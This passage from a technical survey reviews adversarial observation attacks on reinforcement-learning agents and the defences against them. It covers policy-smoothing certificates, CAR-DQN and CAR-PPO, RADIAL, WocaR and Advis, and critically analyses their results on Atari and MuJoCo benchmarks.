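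Within each row, the policy and ε are the same, so the vulnerable states are also the same. Yet on Hopper the MAD attack removes 43% of the reward and SA-RL removes 97%. On Walker2d, someone who tested only with MAD would measure a 2% loss, even though PA-AD can remove 93% of the reward.

Learned adversaries aren't always stronger. On Hopper, PA-AD did slightly less damage than robust Sarsa, which involves no planning. The stronger of the two learned adversaries also varied by task. Training an attacker can fail or stop too early, just like training any other agent, so the lowest figure in a row is only an upper limit on the policy's worst-case return. A better attacker might lower that figure further.

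### Guaranteed returns

A certificate gives a lower limit instead. In the simplest case, no permitted perturbation can change any action along an unattacked run, so the attacked run and its return are identical to the unattacked ones. The argument fails if the attacker can change even one action, because the agent may then enter states that nobody has checked. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered it impossible to certify the total reward in most tasks because of their complex dynamics and rewards.

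Policy smoothing, the defence that adds noise to the agent's observations, offers a way around this. The certificate compares the probabilities of whole episodes with and without an attack. Earlier certificates of this kind mostly concern the average return. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend them to the exponential utility

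(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · return) ], with β < 0.

For β close to zero, this is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times its variance, so a negative β penalises unpredictable returns. An agent whose return is 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean return of 5, but its utility for β = −0.2 is 2.8.

The certificate takes four steps.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation. A perturbation then shifts the centre of the noise.
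2. Bound the effect of the shift. If the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most ε, the total variation distance between the noisy observations with and without it is at most 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier.
3. Apply the same limit to whole episodes. If the attacker changes only the first observation, everything afterwards follows the same rules in both cases, so the distance can't grow.
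4. Find the lowest utility among all distributions of episodes within that distance. This is a convex problem that reduces to two unknown numbers, which one can estimate from simulated episodes without an attacker. The final bound allows for sampling error at 99% confidence.

For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.9 without an attack. With σ = ε = 0.05, the distance in step 2 is at most 0.38, so no attack of that size can reduce the average below 0.52, whatever the dynamics.

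Step 3 makes the strong assumption that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Li, Panda and Xiang defend it by noting that an early change affects everything that follows, but this doesn't rule out later changes doing more harm. The earlier theory of policy smoothing gives a better justification, because for Euclidean budgets it reduces an attacker that adapts over time to one that uses its whole budget at the start.

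The budget ε covers the entire episode, whereas the SA-MDP attacker gets a new budget at every step. Perturbations of length 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps have a total Euclidean length of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. With σ = 0.05, the distance in step 2 is 0.998, so the guarantee is almost worthless. Increasing σ strengthens the guarantee but makes the agent's observations less useful.

Li, Panda and Xiang computed certificates for CartPole, Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and a machine-replacement problem. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees than policies trained for the average return, especially with large budgets. This was true even when the certificate concerned the average return. In Lunar Lander, the guarantee rose as they lowered β in training from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8, where the policy had become too cautious.

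One reason may be that large budgets bring the distance in step 2 close to 1. The bound then depends mostly on the worst episodes the agent can have without an attack, and training to avoid risk makes those episodes less bad.

The machine-replacement problem suggests another reason. The agent observes a machine's wear on a scale from 0 to 10 and decides when to repair it. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine has reached the last stage of wear. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse agent uses a lower threshold. If its threshold is 5 and the attacker reports two units too little wear, it still repairs the machine at 7. An agent with a threshold of 7 would wait until 9, when the repair costs 5. (The printed transition probabilities never let the machine reach the last stage, which must be a misprint.)

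### Making successful attacks less costly

The cautious maintenance policy reduces the damage when an attacker changes its decisions, but doesn't prevent the attacker from changing them. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that robust training often neglects reducing the damage. Many methods train a policy to keep its action the same when the observation changes slightly, which makes successful attacks rarer. But the policy still maximises return on the assumption that its actions will be correct, so it may take risks that allow a single successful attack to cause a large loss.

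They propose to minimise the loss itself, which they call the adversarial counterfactual error. It is the return the agent could expect if its observation were true and nobody interfered, minus its return under attack, given its belief about the true state. The agent can't compute this error directly, so they use a surrogate. At each step, they subtract the reward the agent expects given its belief from the reward for the chosen action in the observed state. The surrogate is the discounted sum of these differences.

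The theorem bounds the difference between the surrogate and the true error by γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ limits how much the attack can change the probabilities of the next observation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K can be as high as 100, which makes the bound 9,900 · Ξ. The error can't exceed 100, so the theorem is informative only if Ξ is below about 0.01. In a deterministic game, Ξ is 1 whenever the attacker shows a different next frame. The surrogate may still be a useful training signal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that minimising it limits the loss.

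Schott and colleagues limit the attacker instead. In their example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. It can recover from a heavily distorted observation in an open field, but the same distortion makes crossing the bridge nearly impossible. If training uses the same ε everywhere, that ε is either too small to teach the agent anything in the field or too large for the bridge.

A reward-preserving attack adapts to the state. Each state-action pair has two values: the best achievable without an attack and the best achievable under the worst permitted attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still achieve the lower value plus a fraction α of the difference. If the two values are 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, the adapted policy must be able to achieve at least 68. The agent in training can still earn less, because it may not have adapted yet.

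The choice of α also affects which risks the agent learns to avoid. Schott and colleagues show that a safer option becomes preferable roughly when its advantage in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage without an attack. If the bridge is worth 10 and a detour 8 without an attack, the detour has to be better by more than 3 in the worst case when α = 0.6, while an advantage of 0.9 is enough when α = 0.3.

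In deep reinforcement learning, these best values are unknown, so Schott and colleagues estimate them from a lagging copy of the policy being trained. A separate network predicts the return for different perturbation sizes. At each step, the method finds the largest of 40 candidate sizes that preserves enough reward, then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit.

They tested this on HalfCheetah, starting from a trained agent and continuing for 30 million steps. Agents trained against a fixed perturbation size were robust mainly to that size. Drawing sizes uniformly at random gave broader protection. Reward-preserving training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns than random sizes, both without an attack and at every perturbation size they tested. Each setting had only three training runs. The main experiments also used a one-step gradient attack for both training and testing,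 so they don't show how much return these agents could lose to a learned adversary.

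## Training for uniform closeness: algorithms and tests

Li and colleagues used their theory to design consistent adversarial robust DQN (CAR-DQN), a training method that aims to reduce the largest Bellman error instead of the average. No agent can check every point of a continuous state space, so CAR-DQN minimises an approximation of this error. In tests, the resulting agents are far harder to attack, though probably for a somewhat different reason than the one in the theory.

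### From the largest error to a usable loss

The derivation starts from the largest Bellman error, with each error multiplied by the density d(s, a) of the agent's visits:

sup over s and a of d(s, a) · |TQ(s, a) − Q(s, a)|.

Altered frames don't count here, because their density is zero. Li and colleagues then rewrite the expression using B(s), the set of observations that the attacker can show in state s:

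sup over s and a of d(s, a) · max over s̃ in B(s) of |TQ(s̃, a) − Q(s̃, a)|.

They present the two expressions as equal, which would be true if all states had the same density, because every s̃ is itself a state. When densities differ, the second expression can be much larger, because it weights an error at s̃ by the density of the visited state s. The mistake is useful, because this step brings the unvisited altered frames into the loss.

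The agent can't estimate the target TQ(s̃, a), because rewards and next states come from the true state s. CAR-DQN therefore uses the target at s:

sup over s and a of d(s, a) · max over s̃ in B(s) of |TQ(s, a) − Q(s̃, a)|.

By the triangle inequality, this changes the loss by at most the largest weighted difference between the targets at s and s̃. If rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state, Li and colleagues prove that the difference is at most

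ε · M · (L_r + γ · C · L_P),

where M is the highest visit density and the bracket has the same form as in the convergence bound for their robust operator. The cost is proportional to ε, but it need not be small. Leaving out the weights, with γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, L_r = 0, L_P = 1 and ε = 1/255, it is 0.39. A Bellman error of that size could remain even if training brought the loss to zero. The sup-norm stability bound divides it by 1 − γ, so the value error could be as large as 39.

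Even the exact solution, Q*, doesn't bring the new loss to zero. On the line from −1 to 1 with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, Q* changes by up to 0.1 within a ball, so its unweighted loss is about 0.1 although its Bellman error is zero. Li and colleagues warn that pushing the training loss below the difference between the targets may increase the true Bellman error and make training unstable. In Atari games, replacing the target need not add any error, because we can choose to give an altered frame the target of the frame it came from.

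The loss still contains a supremum over all states. In practice, the agent draws a batch of 32 transitions from its memory and computes the worst error around each one:

f_i = max over s̃ in B(s_i) of |y_i − Q(s̃, a_i)|.

Here y_i is the usual DQN target, with next-state values from a lagging copy of the network. Training only on the largest f_i would discard the other 31 transitions. CAR-DQN instead minimises the weighted sum of all the f_i, with weights

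α_i = exp(f_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(f_j/λ).

Suppose a batch has two transitions, with errors of 1 and 2. Their weights are 27% and 73% with λ = 1, and 47.5% and 52.5% with λ = 10. As λ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the larger error. With λ = ∞, the loss is a plain average.

Li and colleagues try two methods of estimating the error at the worst s̃ in each ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for this s̃ but may miss it and so underestimate the error. Interval bound propagation passes the whole range of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer. It tends to overestimate the error because the ranges it computes can be too wide. For example, if a unit subtracts one input from another and both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the method gives the output a range of −0.2 to 0.2, even if the two inputs always rise and fall together and the true range is narrower.

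In the estimate with 400 pits, the two maximums in the loss behave very differently. The pits cover 0.02% of the line, so a batch of 32 random states has a 0.6% chance of including one in a pit, and taking the largest error across the batch would rarely help. But every ball of radius 0.01 contains several pits, so a complete search of the ball would find an error of about 3 around almost every state. A search that follows the slope would miss such narrow pits, but interval bounds always include them.

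### CAR-PPO and the older methods

In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the idea to PPO with CAR-PPO. PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. CAR-PPO evaluates this objective at the altered observation that makes the objective worst. If the advantage is positive, this is the observation at which the new policy is least likely to take the action, and if it is negative, the observation at which the policy is most likely to take it. The method weights the samples as CAR-DQN does and adds the result to the ordinary PPO loss.

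They compare both methods with three older ones:

- SA, by Zhang and colleagues, penalises the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an attacker can cause.
- RADIAL is the penalty on overlapping value ranges from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*.
- WocaR trains a second network to estimate the return under attack, and favours actions for which this estimate is high. It also includes a version of the SA penalty with more weight on states where a bad action costs most.

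RADIAL also has a version for PPO. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes this version as assuming that a good action has the lowest probability an attacker can give it, and a bad action the highest. CAR-PPO is built on the same worst case, but it searches for the worst observation instead of using bounds, and it weights the samples unequally instead of averaging them.

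The weights may matter little in practice, since Li and colleagues used values of λ between 10 and 10,000 for CAR-PPO. If the losses of two samples differ by 1, their weights differ by about 10% for λ = 10 and 0.1% for λ = 1,000. A few samples can still dominate, because the loss for a bad action has no upper limit.

### Results on four Atari games

Li and colleagues started from a standard DQN trained for 6 million steps on each game. They then trained it with the robust loss for another 4.5 million steps, raising ε gradually from 0 to 1/255. For comparison, they used the published SA and RADIAL agents and trained WocaR themselves. They ran two attacks, ten-step PGD and MinBest. Both perturb one frame at a time to make the agent's preferred action less likely.

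The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, without an attack and under a PGD attack with ε = 1/255. All the robust agents in the table were trained with bounds rather than a search.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA | RADIAL | WocaR | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 |
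| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 1,350 / 1,348 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 46,224 / 45,990 | 43,686 / 45,636 | 49,398 / 49,456 |

All four methods work, but CAR-DQN is clearly ahead only on RoadRunner, where it beats RADIAL by about 8% under attack. The published standard errors, about 1,000 points for each of these two agents, reflect variation between episodes, so they don't show how much retraining would change the scores.

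Li and colleagues support their consistency assumption by citing the close agreement between CAR-DQN's natural and attacked returns, which held across five training runs per game. But the other three methods' final natural and attacked scores agree just as closely, so the agreement doesn't favour CAR-DQN's loss over theirs.

The training curves do show an advantage for CAR-DQN. The natural returns of SA and WocaR fell during training on BankHeist, as did RADIAL's on RoadRunner. Li and colleagues attribute this to penalties that conflict with the ordinary training loss. CAR-DQN has no separate penalty, and its returns mostly rose and then stayed high, although Li and colleagues report occasional instability for it too. CAR-DQN took 14 hours to train, compared with 12 for RADIAL, 20 for WocaR and 27 for SA.

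The search-based version is weaker under attack. On RoadRunner, it scores 49,700 without an attack and 43,286 under PGD, still far above the 33,380 and 20,482 that SA scores with the same kind of search.

### What the norm comparison isolates

To test whether the sup norm is necessary, Li and colleagues also trained agents on the L_1 and L_2 Bellman errors. These are the returns without an attack and under PGD with ε = 1/255:

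| Game | L_1 | L_2 | Sup-norm surrogate (CAR-DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 27 | 1,315 / 19 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 30,620 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

Li and colleagues write that the results are highly consistent with their theorem, and that the L_1 and L_2 agents fall close to the lowest possible scores. But the attack barely affects the L_2 agent on Freeway, although its score of 21.8 is poor to begin with. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. An agent that always moved forward would score some points, and altered observations could not mislead it. The L_2 agent may have learned a similar policy.

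The columns also differ in more than the norm. The L_1 and L_2 agents trained only on true observations. CAR-DQN's loss adds both a search for the worst observation in each ball and unequal weighting of transitions, so we can't tell from the table which of the two caused the difference in results.

Li and colleagues separate them in another experiment by varying λ. With λ = ∞, the loss averages over transitions, as the L_1 loss does, but still takes the worst case inside each ball.

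| Game | λ = 0 (largest error only) | λ = 1 | λ = ∞ (plain average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 20.6 / 20.7 |
| Freeway | 31.6 / 31.5 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 31.5 / 30.9 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 1,289 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 1,326 / 1,316 |
| RoadRunner | 25,160 / 24,540 | 49,500 / 48,230 | 40,890 / 36,760 |

On RoadRunner, adding the local worst case to a plain average raises the return under attack from 0 to 36,760. Weighting the transitions with λ = 1 adds another 11,470. In the other three games, the local worst case accounts for more than 90% of the improvement.

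Using only the largest error in the batch, which is closest to the sup norm, gives worse results on RoadRunner. Li and colleagues attribute this to discarding the other transitions. On RoadRunner, values of λ between 0.5 and 10 all gave similar results, so the method doesn't depend on a precise choice of λ.

So most of the robustness seems to come from taking the worst case over perturbations near each state. This is compatible with the theorem, which treats every observation that the attacker can show as an ordinary state, so a small sup-norm error means a small error at all of them. In an Atari game, the agent never visits the altered frames, but CAR-DQN's loss includes them whether it then averages the errors over transitions or takes the largest.

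A more direct test of the norm, which Li and colleagues don't report, would be to train an agent on the largest error across true observations, without searching inside the balls. There is little reason to expect such an agent to be robust in Atari, since its training wouldn't constrain its values at altered frames.

### Larger attacks and certified actions

CAR-DQN's lead on RoadRunner disappears when the attack is larger than the one it trained for. RADIAL scores 42,162 at ε = 3/255 and CAR-DQN 28,588, although both trained with ε = 1/255. Li and colleagues then trained both methods with larger values of ε:

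| Method and training ε | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL, 1/255 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| CAR-DQN, 1/255 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |
| RADIAL, 3/255 | 34,656 | 35,094 | 35,082 | 32,770 |
| CAR-DQN, 3/255 | 47,348 | 46,284 | 43,578 | 27,060 |
| RADIAL, 5/255 | 35,160 | 36,158 | 36,732 | 34,826 |
| CAR-DQN, 5/255 | 42,545 | 43,230 | 37,845 | 39,235 |

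CAR-DQN does better than RADIAL every time the attack is the same size as in training, but RADIAL does better against larger attacks. RADIAL's penalty disappears only if the chosen action stays ahead of the others by a margin under the worst attack within the training limit ε. This margin leaves some protection against larger attacks, but RADIAL's natural return falls sharply when the training ε increases.

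The margin is also hard to set. Without an attack, RADIAL scores 46,224 when the margin is half the difference between the two actions' values, 14,678 when it is a quarter, and 3,992 when it is three quarters.

The attacks in these tests choose each perturbation separately, so an attacker that plans ahead might do more damage. Certification protects against such attackers too, in the frames it covers. On RoadRunner at ε = 1/255, RADIAL certified 99.4% of frames, WocaR 95.6%, SA 81.9% and CAR-DQN, the agent with the highest return under attack, only 76.0%. CAR-DQN's rate was at least 97% in the other three games.

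Agents with similar scores can also have very different certification rates. In the norm comparison, a CAR-DQN agent with almost the same returns on RoadRunner had 94.7% of its frames certified. At ε = 3/255 and 5/255, none of the CAR-DQN agents trained at 1/255 had any certified frames, including one that still won every point in Pong. The Lipschitz network SortRL had higher certification rates than CAR-DQN in all four games at ε = 1/255.

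### Simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested CAR-PPO on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Because results vary widely between training runs, they trained 17 agents per method and reported the one with medium performance. The six attacks were random noise, an attack based on an ordinary critic, MAD, robust Sarsa, and the learned adversaries SA-RL and PA-AD. The table shows each method's lowest average return across these attacks. CAR-PPO appears twice, once with a PGD search for the worst observation and once with SGLD, a gradient search that adds random noise at each step.

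| Task | Ordinary PPO | SA | RADIAL | WocaR | CAR-PPO, SGLD | CAR-PPO, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (ε = 0.075) | 79 | 1,286 | 993 | 1,171 | 1,990 | 1,652 |
| Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | 336 | 997 | 426 | 1,064 | 3,134 | 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | −213 | 1,443 | 1,327 | 2,270 | 3,888 | 4,860 |
| Ant (ε = 0.15) | −3,107 | 2,355 | 2,364 | 1,830 | 3,088 | 3,099 |

These improvements are much larger than those in Atari, with little loss of natural return. Without an attack, CAR-PPO with PGD gets a return of 5,053 on HalfCheetah and 4,755 on Walker2d, slightly more than ordinary PPO. On Ant it gets 5,029, compared with 5,381 for ordinary PPO.

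However, the choice of λ probably makes CAR-PPO look better than it is. Li and colleagues list its results for three values of λ for each task and search method. In seven of the eight cases, the agent in the main table has the highest worst-case return of the three. On Walker2d with PGD, the worst-case return is 1,098 for λ = 10, 4,303 for λ = 100 and 1,362 for λ = 1,000. A peak this narrow may be due more to differences between training runs than to λ.

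CAR-PPO with PGD keeps some of its advantage at other values of λ. On HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2d, it beats all three older methods at every λ tested, though twice by a small margin on Walker2d. On Hopper, it beats SA at only one of the three λ settings.

Agents trained with an average or squared-average divergence instead of CAR-PPO's loss did well without an attack and under weak attacks, but poorly under strong ones. As with DQN, the loss may not explain the whole difference, because CAR-PPO also adds altered observations to the training.

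### Robust training in 2026

In these four Atari games, several methods now make agents nearly immune to the tested attacks of one brightness level. For simulated robots, researchers are still working out how to measure robustness. The attacks Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD all train a network, and their strength varies with settings such as the learning rate. Andam and colleagues show that the measured worst case depends on how many attackers they try. They ran 432 versions of PA-AD against agents from six training methods, and the strongest 5% of attackers overlapped little from one method to the next. Researchers who tune an attacker against one agent and reuse it on another may therefore badly overestimate the second agent's robustness.

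They trained 2,328 attackers per agent, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. This took about 8,300 processor-hours per task for six methods. They argue against judging an agent by its average return across attackers, because a good average can hide a few catastrophic failures. In one comparison of five agents, an agent that failed badly against some attackers had a higher mean and median return than one that never failed badly.

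Andam and colleagues also introduced a training method, Advis. It estimates the return under attack by reweighting ordinary training episodes. Suppose an episode contains three good actions, and an attacker could reduce the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.4, a ratio of 0.8. The episode would be 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 times as likely under attack, so Advis gives it about half its usual weight. This requires no extra episodes and no second network. Over hundreds of steps, the product of the ratios can become extremely small or large, so Advis uses short stretches of each episode.

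Multiplying the ratios accounts for attacks that continue over several steps, which the losses of SA, RADIAL and CAR-PPO don't do. But the calculation still scores each action by its advantage without later attacks, so it could miss an attack plan like the one in the delivery-robot example.

The table shows the return without an attack and the lowest return against any learned attacker. ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an attacker, which is SA-RL in one version and PA-AD in the other.

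| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| ATLA with SA-RL | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| ATLA with PA-AD | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

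Advis has the best worst-case return in all three tasks, though its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah is too small to mean much. In exchange, it has the lowest natural return on Hopper and the second lowest on Walker2d. On Walker2d, SA does better than Advis if one averages over more than about the worst 2% of attackers.

WocaR was the best of the older methods on HalfCheetah in Li and colleagues' tests, with a worst case of 2,270, but it came last here. The number of attackers is one possible reason, but Andam and colleagues also wrote new implementations, used a newer version of the simulator, and left out the SA penalty that WocaR normally includes. They also found that WocaR's published code omits the extra weight on critical states in its description. Rankings from different studies are therefore hard to compare. CAR-PPO is not in the main comparison, so we don't know how much of its advantage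 would remain after such a search for attackers.

Another option is to clean up the observations without retraining the agent. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested several such defences on a simulated moon lander and a highway-driving task. Its score is the average return over a range of ε, relative to the return without attack or defence. For a lander trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, PGD lowered the score to 0.59, and averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75. But in the driving task, where attacks barely affected the SAC agent, the same averaging cut the score from 1.00 to about 0.53, and a detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones cut it to 0.17. The attacks ignored the defence, so even the defences that helped may fail against an attacker that knows about them.

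Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested attackers that adapt to the defence in *ARB4WM*, and found that cleaning up the images recovered little of the return lost to these attackers. They studied four agents related to Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and keeps an internal state that it updates with every image. Attacks on the agents' value estimates or internal state could do as much damage as attacks directly on their actions, and perturbations early in an episode were especially harmful. CAR-DQN's loss limits how far the values can move when the current observation changes, but an agent with memory would also need protection against errors that stay in its internal state after the attack stops.
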